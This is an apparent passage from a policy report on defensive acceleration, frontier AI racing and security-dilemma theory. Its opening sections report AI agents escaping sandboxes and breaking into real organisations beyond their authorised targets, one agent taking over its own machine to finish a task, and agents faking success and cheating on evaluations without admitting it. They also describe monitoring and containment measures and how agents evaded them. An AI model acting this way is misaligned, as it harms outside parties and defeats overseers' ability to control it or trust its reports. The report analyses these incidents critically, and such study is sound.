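Cyber testing was not the only cause of the Hugging Face breach. The message board and the first escapes appeared in ordinary training. The research model, which powered about 95% of the agents that METR linked to the attack, had been trained for abilities any company might want from a general-purpose model, including persistence and working with other agents. OpenAI could therefore have given up cyberdefence and still trained agents that looked for ways out of their sandboxes. The cyber test added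 an instruction to attack something and removed the usual filters.

Some of the risk looks avoidable by removing impossible tasks, which give models a strong incentive to cheat and provide no useful information. But it is hard to distinguish these from tasks that only a better model could solve, which testers particularly want to know about.

### When a defensive agent fails

Restricted release mainly guards against people who would deliberately use a model to cause harm. In these incidents, nobody had asked for an attack on a real organisation. Defenders who rely on agents like these therefore also face the risk that their own system may do something harmful while trying to complete a legitimate task.

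The break-ins can't show how often this would happen in defensive work, because the agents had been told to attack a target, though they attacked the wrong one. But similar behaviour has appeared in harmless tasks. During training, one OpenAI agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the website had no control for it. The agent took over its own machine to change the time, and the training process rewarded it. Philipp's proof-writing agents, whose job was entirely defensive, also found ways to report success without achieving it, though they damaged only their own work. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating in cyber evaluations tried to cheat, and that models didn't reliably admit it afterwards.

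Suppose a hospital asks an agent to repair its servers overnight and produce a report showing no remaining flaws, but one flaw can't be repaired because the supplier has gone out of business. A persistent agent with broad permissions could cause a security problem for the hospital without any attacker being involved, either by disabling the scanner that detects the flaw or by breaking into another organisation that still has the supplier's code.

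The AI exception therefore has to cover defenders' systems as well as attackers'. It matters most for adapted frontier models that act for long periods with little supervision, and hardly applies to a proof checker or a narrow detector that can only raise an alarm. This supports Buterin's original preference for tools over agents. Unlike the hostile AIs in Kokotajlo's scenario, the agents in these incidents weren't sabotaging defences on purpose, but the incidents show that an AI can become an intruder without having hostile goals.

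### Whether better containment is enough

Defenders of testing can reply that these were ordinary security failures, and that it is better to find them in a test than after release. The programmer Simon Willison found the AISI incident "entirely unsurprising" because the agents had open internet access and no cyber filters. AISI and Anthropic have tightened their controls. OpenAI has added separate layers of isolation and software that monitors agents' written reasoning. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

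OpenAI also repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products, and found that the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging for defenders, who could keep those protections even if they need a model that refuses less. But these are OpenAI's own preliminary results, and a company running tens of thousands of agents would still see some failures after a hundredfold reduction.

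Testing only partly does its job when it reveals a danger by harming an outsider, and the testers did not always notice these incidents promptly. AISI's security team caught its incident and stopped the agents within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been active since 25 July, three days earlier. OpenAI's test was measuring skill at exploiting flaws, and the victim discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, but the company found none until it searched its records in July.

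The first rebuild of OpenAI's store kept agents off the internet for about two days, until they exploited a different, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI has designed its new controls assuming that agents may break through any single layer.

Better training may help where containment fails, but the results so far conflict. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. But AISI reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on, in order to reach its users.

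Some of that increase may reflect greater skill, because a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that success on its easiest real-world hacking tasks rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra. To separate skill from willingness, AISI could count how often each model starts an unauthorised attack, whether or not it succeeds. If Astra starts them no more often than Sol, its training hasn't made it less restrained, but each attack is more dangerous because it is more likely to succeed.

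## Statements that present defence as a reason to build frontier AI

OpenAI and Anthropic kept training stronger models after these incidents, and both often give defence as a reason. Their statements show which arguments they will make in public, and their later actions show how far they kept to them. Documents can't show motives, because a company that wants to protect hospitals could publish the same words as one that wants a respectable reason for its next training run. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, as Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*, so they had reason to care how investors saw them.

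### Staying near the frontier to influence it

OpenAI first argued for building frontier AI in its Charter, without mentioning attackers. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered the Charter that April. In it, OpenAI warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It decided that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient, and said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society. In the same month, Clark (2018) told the US Congress that much of OpenAI's research was about pushing the frontier of capabilities in specific areas.

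The Charter also promised that if a careful project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI left this promise out of new principles in April 2026, although the Charter was still on its website in June. Also in April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things. His answer was to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. A supporter of d/acc might welcome this, but OpenAI has since kept its strongest cyber abilities for approved users.

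Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) treats AI itself as the threat. Anthropic argues that the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how these methods change as models grow. It also expects that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people working with them could prove it. In Sandbrink and colleagues' terms, this is an argument for safety technology rather than defensive technology.

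Anthropic considered but rejected doing the research on smaller models. It acknowledged that safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and at first it acted on that worry. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, releasing it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also left most of its capabilities research unpublished. By April 2026, however, Anthropic was announcing a model that outperformed every earlier one on AISI's simulated network attack.

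An Anthropic researcher writes in *The Checklist* that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, so a shortage of computing power or a failed training run would endanger that work. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls it a false dichotomy to discuss safety and capabilities separately, because the company's best safety work came from its most capable models. It adds that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must rise. Outsiders can't easily check whether it has, because neither has an agreed unit of measurement. These arguments give a company a reason to stay close to the frontier, but studying frontier models doesn't obviously require advancing the frontier.

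### Giving defenders a head start

By 2026 both companies had come to present attackers as the main threat in their arguments about cybersecurity. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it predicted that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, perhaps to people who weren't committed to deploying them safely. It promised defenders a "durable advantage" and ruled out a general release until it had better safeguards. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large projects of this kind.

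These reasons explain whom Anthropic chose to supply, but not why it trained the model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the model's strength in cybersecurity as "a direct result" of its general ability, which fits Carlini and colleagues' account of its training. On that evidence, Anthropic found a defensive use for a general model it would have built anyway. But in the April announcement, Anthropic also wrote that the new cyber abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. This is a level 4 argument because it treats a danger created by frontier models as a reason to stay ahead in building them.

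Anthropic was more pessimistic in a draft it accidentally leaked about two weeks before the launch. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, quotes the draft's warning about coming models that could exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders". Both texts could be right if defenders will fall behind without early access, though only the published one is optimistic in the way product launches usually are. Schneier, in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the project "very much a PR play". He was judging Anthropic's motives from outside, and the company could have wanted both publicity and safer software.

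In October Anthropic widened access by letting security teams apply to a three-tier programme. Every tier includes the company's most capable models with fewer blocks on cyber work.

Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* repeats a report that in June 2026 Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, for offensive cyber operations. This is consistent with the Glasswing announcement, in which Anthropic mentioned talks with officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities. It shows that the lead Anthropic wants for democracies includes the ability to attack. The same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models. A government can therefore overrule a company's choice of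 defenders, which matters for an international project like Glasswing.

OpenAI's reasoning was very similar. VPN Central's *OpenAI releases five-point plan to strengthen AI-powered cyber defense* summarises the company's plan from 29 April 2026, three weeks after Glasswing began. OpenAI expected attackers to get useful AI tools through public systems and open-source alternatives as techniques spread. VPN Central calls OpenAI's response "controlled acceleration", meaning trusted defenders should gain advanced abilities faster than attackers can adapt. Both companies assume these abilities will spread whatever they do, but each also influences how soon others have a new model to imitate.

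### Biodefence that keeps pace with AI

OpenAI has also invested in companies that defend against biological weapons. *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (Seetharaman, 2025) reports that OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio in November 2025, a month after backing the biosecurity software company Valthos. Red Queen Bio's co-founder, Hannu Rajaniemi, wants the AI industry's defences to grow at least as fast as the abilities of people who would misuse its models. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that one of the best ways to reduce risk was "more technology".

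Some of OpenAI's leaders had a financial interest in the deal. Altman and board member Nicole Seligman had invested in Helix Nano, the company from which Red Queen Bio emerged, and were to receive shares in the new firm. Kwon had an indirect stake that OpenAI valued at less than $2,500. OpenAI said they took no part in approving the investment, and that its chief compliance officer and board members without a conflict of interest had reviewed it.

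Rajaniemi's goal of having defences keep up with AI doesn't require faster AI, and would be easier to meet if AI slowed down. But Red Queen Bio's method relies on the leading models, which gives the company some reason to want the next ones. TechInformed's *OpenAI leads $15 million seed in Red Queen Bio for AI biosecurity* describes a plan to map the biological threats that AI makes possible and prepare medical countermeasures in advance, using leading models, automated laboratories and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for doing well.

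In May 2026 OpenAI began to describe its work in language close to Buterin's. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced steps towards "defensive acceleration in biology", meaning that frontier AI should give a real advantage to people who build society's defences. Buterin's programme also requires that the technology not concentrate power. OpenAI chooses which institutions may use its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, and can withdraw access later. Its first partners included Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders by their likely function, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which wants to speed up vaccine development through its 100 Days Mission.

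OpenAI gave its reasons more fully in June, in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). It wants to build the strongest defensive uses with trusted partners before "less responsible actors" can do harm with similar abilities. It doesn't present frontier AI as a complete defence, since the plan also covers masks, cleaner air and better DNA screening, and OpenAI says biodefence depends on laboratories, factories and public health services as well as technology. OpenAI also promises to measure both how much its models could help attackers and how much they help experts, which is the comparison that Hong and colleagues' trial couldn't make.

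Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise acknowledges that abilities which speed up drug discovery could also make it cheaper and easier for attackers to develop dangerous viruses.

### Declaring a model dangerous

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first model it treated as High in biology. In February 2026, it rated a model High in cybersecurity for the first time. It also offered $10 million in credits for cybersecurity work, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*.

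A model reaches the next level, Critical, in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert tests, Astra had escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

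OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating, which required the company to add stronger safeguards. OpenAI itself set the threshold, rated the model and judged the safeguards sufficient, though it also promised to let government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

OpenAI said that models like Astra should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and called helping defenders a central part of its approach to safety. It didn't claim in either statement that it had trained Astra for defence. As with Glasswing, defence was mainly a reason for distributing the model in a certain way.

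Anthropic's closest equivalent was its April statement that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, the company has also acknowledged that it is becoming less sure how to tell when a model has crossed a threshold, especially in biology.

### Weaker promises and real pauses

The uncertainty about thresholds arose in a policy that Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. In 2023 the company had planned to promise not to develop models beyond a certain capability unless it could meet safety standards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates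 what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, which would need action by governments or several countries. It also requires outside experts to review safety assessments in some cases. In a public roadmap, Anthropic set goals for preventing theft and misuse of its models, for alignment, and for government policy.

Two months later, OpenAI's principles omitted the company's own promise to step aside. Either promise could have required the company that made it to fall behind while its rivals continued. Without them, each company's caution depends more on what its competitors do.

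Yet both companies paused some work that summer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

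The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that OpenAI stopped again in September, pausing training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models could use tools. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By December AISI had tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

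The pauses are evidence against the view that companies race regardless of danger, especially since a company gives up a lot by shelving a model shortly before its release. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop for long, because the companies decided for themselves when to restart, and another break-in might have harmed them more than a few weeks' delay. OpenAI also expects its models to soon do most of its security work, "including defending against other models", so its plan for controlling strong AI relies on having more of it.

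### Calls to slow the whole industry

In June 2026 Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that people might be more likely to lose control of AI that could fully build its own successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company wanted all AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case this happened.

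By September its chief executive no longer wanted to wait for that. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow down now, because AI was already speeding up AI research and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

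- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

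Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for others. Amodei's phrase "pacing the frontier" links to an employees' letter of that name. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents, but he now believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Buterin had similarly argued that anyone who wants a delay should know how they would use the time.

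Amodei still wanted democracies to stay ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against model theft. A slowdown of this kind would reduce the pace of development without changing who leads.

Other companies' leaders supported him, at least in public. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. According to Bloomberg News, which Devor cites, Altman had told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down but worried that competitors wouldn't want to coordinate. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the idea but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding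 them would do little about accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model.

Amodei's clearest statement of the defensive argument is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He expects well-directed AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. He also wants Anthropic near the front because, he argues, a leading company can show that responsible practices work, and competition for staff and customers then pushes others to copy them. For example, Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them. But he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", the spillover that critics of level 4 worry about.

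Amodei called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose large benefits. He said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. In the meantime, he proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of AI self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but this is his own account as the company's chief executive.

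Governments were less willing to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Associated Press also reported, in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), that he refused to hold the industry back. According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. Amodei's support for chip controls makes the accusation easy to understand, whatever his reasons for the proposal.

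The two governments accepted some smaller measures. Amodei welcomed an American hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and pointed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Neither measure limits how fast anyone may improve a model.

### What the companies say they spent

The published figures for defence measure different things, so they can't be added up.

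| Company and purpose | Published figure | What it covers |
|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | up to $100 million | Credits for using Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic, open-source security | $4 million | Donations |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | $10 million | Credits for using its models |
| OpenAI and others, Red Queen Bio | $15 million | The whole investment round, not OpenAI's share |
| OpenAI, monitoring its own models | roughly 20% | Extra computing, as a share of the monitored inference |

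Of Anthropic's $104 million, $100 million is credit for its own model and $4 million is donations. Once the credits run out, Anthropic charges participants $125 for every million tokens the model writes. If that price is above Anthropic's costs, the credits cost the company less than $100 million, and the programme may also win it customers. The donations are a clearer sacrifice, and charities can spend them on people who check and repair flaws.

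OpenAI's monitoring figure is a share of inference, the computing used to run a model. If running a monitored agent costs $1,000, monitoring it costs about $200 more. That is substantial, but it doesn't mean OpenAI spends a fifth of all its computing on safety.

In these announcements, the companies don't compare their spending on defence with their spending on making models more capable. A fair comparison would need to sort money, staff and computing time into common categories, and general training would be hard to classify. Anthropic, for example, could count the cost of training Mythos Preview as defence because partners use the model to find flaws, or as capability because the model is general-purpose.

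## Whether the need for defence justifies racing

Anthropic has called the arrival of strong cyber abilities a reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. The existence of dangerous attackers isn't enough to support that conclusion. A full argument for racing in the name of defence needs five premises:

1. Dangerous AI abilities will arrive at about the same time whatever this developer does.
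2. Adequate defence against them needs frontier models.
3. This developer, or its country, would hold such models more safely than its rivals.
4. It will spend its lead on defence.
5. Racing doesn't shorten the time that everyone else has to prepare.

If all five claims are true, a developer who races gives defenders a head start with almost no downside, but if even one is false, the race may cause more harm than the defence prevents. The table shows that most people who use AI for defence don't need this argument.

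| Premise | Using existing models | Building narrow tools | Adapting a frontier model | Advancing the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The abilities will arrive anyway | Not needed | Not needed | Needed only for the attack skill that the adaptation adds | Needed |
| Defence needs frontier models | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, but an existing model will do | Needed, and the model must be stronger than any so far |
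| This developer is a safer holder | Not needed | Not needed | It must be safe, but not safer than its rivals | Needed |
| It will spend its lead on defence | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Racing costs others no time | Not needed | Not needed | Mostly not needed, because the general model already exists | Needed |

A volunteer who checks her code with a model already on sale can reject all five premises and carry on.

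### Whether the abilities will arrive anyway

Recent history gives this premise some support. In the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had similar cyber skills. AISI also found that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier. If Anthropic had cancelled its model, another company would probably have built a similar one before long.

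The claim that an ability will arrive anyway justifies racing only if it would arrive about as soon without the race. People who make this claim often mean only that it will arrive eventually. An extra year would give defenders another year to patch vulnerabilities. Rivals also learn from the leader, so when they catch up depends partly on when the leader finished.

A similar mistake appears in a 1903 British army memo, which the political scientist Robert Jervis reprints in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to show how planners reason about rivals. The memo was about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, Britain would have wasted its money but would be no worse off militarily. The memo therefore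 favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned that neither side might build. AI developers leave out the same option when they treat a rival's next model as certain. Altman and Amodei have both said they are open to slowing down, and Altman's main worry was that competitors wouldn't coordinate. To that extent, each company's prediction that the others will build their next model helps cause them to build it.

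### Whether defence needs the frontier

The best case for this premise comes from software. Mozilla fixed far more Firefox flaws with Mythos Preview than it had with an older model. If attackers' models can find flaws that defenders' models miss, defenders won't know what to repair.

The argument that defence needs frontier models is weak for most other defensive work. By November, developers had fixed only about 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, so a stronger model would mainly have added to the backlog of unfixed flaws. Air filters don't need a frontier model, and cheap models can already write many software proofs.

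Even a defender who needs a frontier model doesn't necessarily have to build the next one. According to Jervis, the pressure to race depends largely on how much a country would suffer if it fell behind. He gives the example of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. The programme's supporters wrote: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

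The defences that d/acc promotes, such as secure software and clean air, weaken the case for racing even if nobody signs an agreement, because they make it less dangerous to be in second place. They may not be enough against a superintelligence, though. In Kokotajlo's scenario, a country with perfect cyberdefence still faces an army of robots. The premise that falling behind is dangerous is therefore most plausible for superintelligence, the kind of AI that Buterin least wants anyone to build.

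### Whether the racer would be a safer holder

If one of two developers is certain to win the race, it matters which one does, because developers make different choices. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, while models from three other companies promoted them.

However, almost any developer can claim to be the responsible one, and models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations in 2026. In Shapira's *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026), Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that companies don't have the techniques to steer and control superintelligent AI reliably. If he is right, no safe holder exists yet, and being safer than a rival isn't much use. Nielsen adds that national militaries are unlikely to accept models that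 withhold dangerous truths. A claim that one country is the safer holder therefore has to cover its military as well as its companies.

Racing can also wear away the caution that was supposed to justify it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show how in a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
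- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

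A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and there are n teams, each team settles on:

s = µ / (e × n), or 1 if the result is above 1

With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Neither team has a reason to change its choice. If one cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, and winning is worth 0.5 to it, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, so it also loses 0.005. If enmity falls to 0.5, a team gains only half as much from lowering its safety level, and both teams choose complete safety.

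The next table uses the model's formulas to calculate the chance of disaster when µ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team has a reason to take more risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close. AI companies publish many of their test results, so the last column probably fits them best. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. Merging is awkward for d/acc because it makes the race safer by concentrating power.

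Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a team that refuses to cut corners, but the outcome can be calculated from their assumptions. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, and one commits to complete safety. If its rival doesn't believe this and keeps its safety level at 0.5, the careful team wins only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster is still 44%. If the rival does believe it, its best choice is to raise its safety level to about 0.82. The rival then wins two-thirds of the time, but the chance of disaster falls to about 12%. The careful team also benefits, because it builds a successful AI a third of the time, compared with a quarter in the original race.

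These results depend on strong assumptions: one winner takes everything, every precaution slows a team down, a disaster is equally bad for all teams, and rivals respond rationally. A commenter under LessWrong's *ai arms race* tag objects that teams may need some safety for their systems to work at all, which would make neglecting safety less tempting. The model also contains no defenders, so it can't be used to estimate how much a head start would help them. The results do show that a developer can't assume it will be as careful after years of racing as it was at the start.

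### Whether the lead goes to defence and costs nobody time

Anthropic can cite Project Glasswing as evidence that it uses its lead for defence, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have paused some of their training.

A company loses its lead if it waits for defenders to repair flaws before developing a stronger model. If it continues, its partners can use today's model to find flaws while it trains the next one, but the next model may be able to find new flaws before anyone has repaired the old ones. A lead can also be used for attack, as the reported placement of Anthropic's engineers with the National Security Agency suggests. Both companies have dropped promises that could have required them to fall behind.

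The claim that racing does not reduce the time others have is the least secure of the five. A leader shows rivals what is possible, attracts investment to the field and gives rivals something to copy. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up everyone else. However, rivals may already be moving as fast as their money and chips allow, in which case nothing the leader does will speed them up.

Racing can give a few defenders a head start while leaving everyone else less time to prepare. Suppose a rival would have built a dangerous model in month 24. A developer races and finishes its own in month 12. The rival, alarmed, copies what it can and finishes in month 18. The developer's chosen defenders now have a six-month head start, but a school installing filters or a hospital replacing old computers has 18 months to prepare instead of 24. It has only 12 if the developer's own model gets out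 of control or is stolen.

### The security dilemma

Jervis gives a more general reason why rivals might speed up, which he calls the security dilemma. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Bars on the windows protect a house without threatening the neighbours, but the large navy that Britain needed to keep its shipping routes open could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

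The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether rivals can tell the two apart. Jervis combines these two factors into four cases. The AI examples in the table are this report's own.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can't tell attack from defence | The most dangerous case, with arms races and reasons to strike first. Example: a new frontier model while most flaws remain unpatched | A milder dilemma, in which rivals may both be able to feel secure. Example: the same model once repairs reach almost every machine |
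| Rivals can tell them apart | No dilemma, but aggression is still possible. Example: openly published patches while attackers find new flaws faster | The safest case. Example: air filters and verified software |

A general frontier model belongs in the top row, because the same model can find a flaw, attack it and repair it. A foreign government that sees a large training run can't tell which of these uses the model's owner intends. Software also looks closer to the left column than the right, because so many reported flaws are still unpatched.

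D/acc mostly tries to give defence the advantage. Jervis thinks this can only ease the security dilemma, whereas being able to tell defence from attack comes close to ending it. A fort, one of his examples, seems recognisably defensive because it can't advance into another country. Similarly, a proof that protects one hospital's software can't be used to break into another's. Weapons that rely on surprise, however, are almost always offensive. A government's secret collection of software flaws relies on surprise, because the flaws lose their value once the targets have patched them. Publishing a flaw together with its fix is therefore a clearer sign of defence than any statement a company could make about its intentions.

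Even recognisable defences can cause alarm if they make it safer for their owner to attack. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany's western forts could keep France out, the countries of central Europe would "begin to feel very differently about their foreign policies". Rohlf raises the same worry about AI in *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma* (2024). He expects AI to help defenders of computer networks much more than attackers, but he thinks weaker states, which now have cheap access to powerful countries' networks, might respond to losing it with an arms race.

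Jervis also gives people who want to race their best reply. If attack has a large enough advantage, pure defence may cost too much, and even a peaceful state will want offensive weapons. That state would have a real need to race, but its racing would still endanger everyone else.

### What happened with missile defence

Missile defence is a good test because an interceptor looks like a purely defensive weapon. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson pressed the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, for talks on missile defence. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, the American record, reports that Kosygin replied that offensive weapons caused much more of the world's tension than defensive ones. Later that day the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged limits on both, and Kosygin said he would agree if they considered the whole arms race together.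 The Foreign Service Journal (2020) reports that Soviet leaders were baffled by the idea that limiting defence could ever be good.

Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, explains the American reasoning that if the United States and the Soviet Union both built missile defences, each would build more missiles to get through the other's defences, and then more interceptors to stop the other's new missiles. The declassified files also show that missile defence had an offensive use. In 1969 Henry Kissinger advised President Nixon that a ban on it was probably not in America's interest, because a ban would make it easier for the Soviet Union to retaliate after an American first strike.

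By 1972 both sides had accepted the case for limits. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned nationwide shields and limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*. The United States withdrew in 2002. The dispute returned in 2025, when President Trump announced a national shield called Golden Dome. China said at once that it had "clear offensive implications", as TRT World's *China reckons US 'Golden Dome' plan risks space militarisation* reports. Russia at first called it a sovereign matter for the United States, but by January 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, a senior Russian official, had called it highly provocative, according to Fox News' *Russia reportedly slams Trump's Golden Dome as 'provocative'*.

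The case supports Jervis's view that rivals judge a defence by what it would allow its owner to do. It also shows that bitter rivals can agree to limit one. But supporters of racing can cite it too, since Nixon and Kissinger used their unfinished shield as a bargaining chip. Interceptors also sit at fixed sites where the other side can count them, whereas nobody has yet built a reliable way to check what a rival's AI chips are doing. Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that Jervis himself later argued that the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War. If so, the shields may have intensified the rivalry without causing it.

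### Buterin's objection to a race for dominance

Buterin applies similar reasoning to AI in *d/acc*. He discusses a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should race to a decisive advantage and then more or less force China to accept a limit on how many AI machines it runs. Buterin thinks this "could combine the flaws of multipolar races and centralization". Everyone would have a reason to cut corners during the race, and afterwards the rest of the world would have to trust the one country that controlled the technology. If limits are necessary, he would rather negotiate ones that apply equally to everyone, even though that is hard.

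Supporters of a race can reply with Buterin's own warning, in the same essay, that "not advancing is unstable", because whoever finds the best way to cheat will get ahead. A careful company that stops alone may leave the frontier to a careless one.

This reply is stronger against a company that stops alone than against Buterin's proposal. His soft pause would stop all the large AI computers at once, so careful developers would not fall behind careless ones unless somebody cheated. But nobody has built the chips it requires, and governments may never agree to them. Without them, a developer has to choose between racing and restraint without knowing how its rivals will respond. The race model suggests that restraint works much better when rivals can see it and believe in it. The proposal for dominance also risks intensifying the race, because China would have every reason to speed up as soon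 as it believed that the United States meant to win and then dictate terms.

### Signs that distinguish defence from racing

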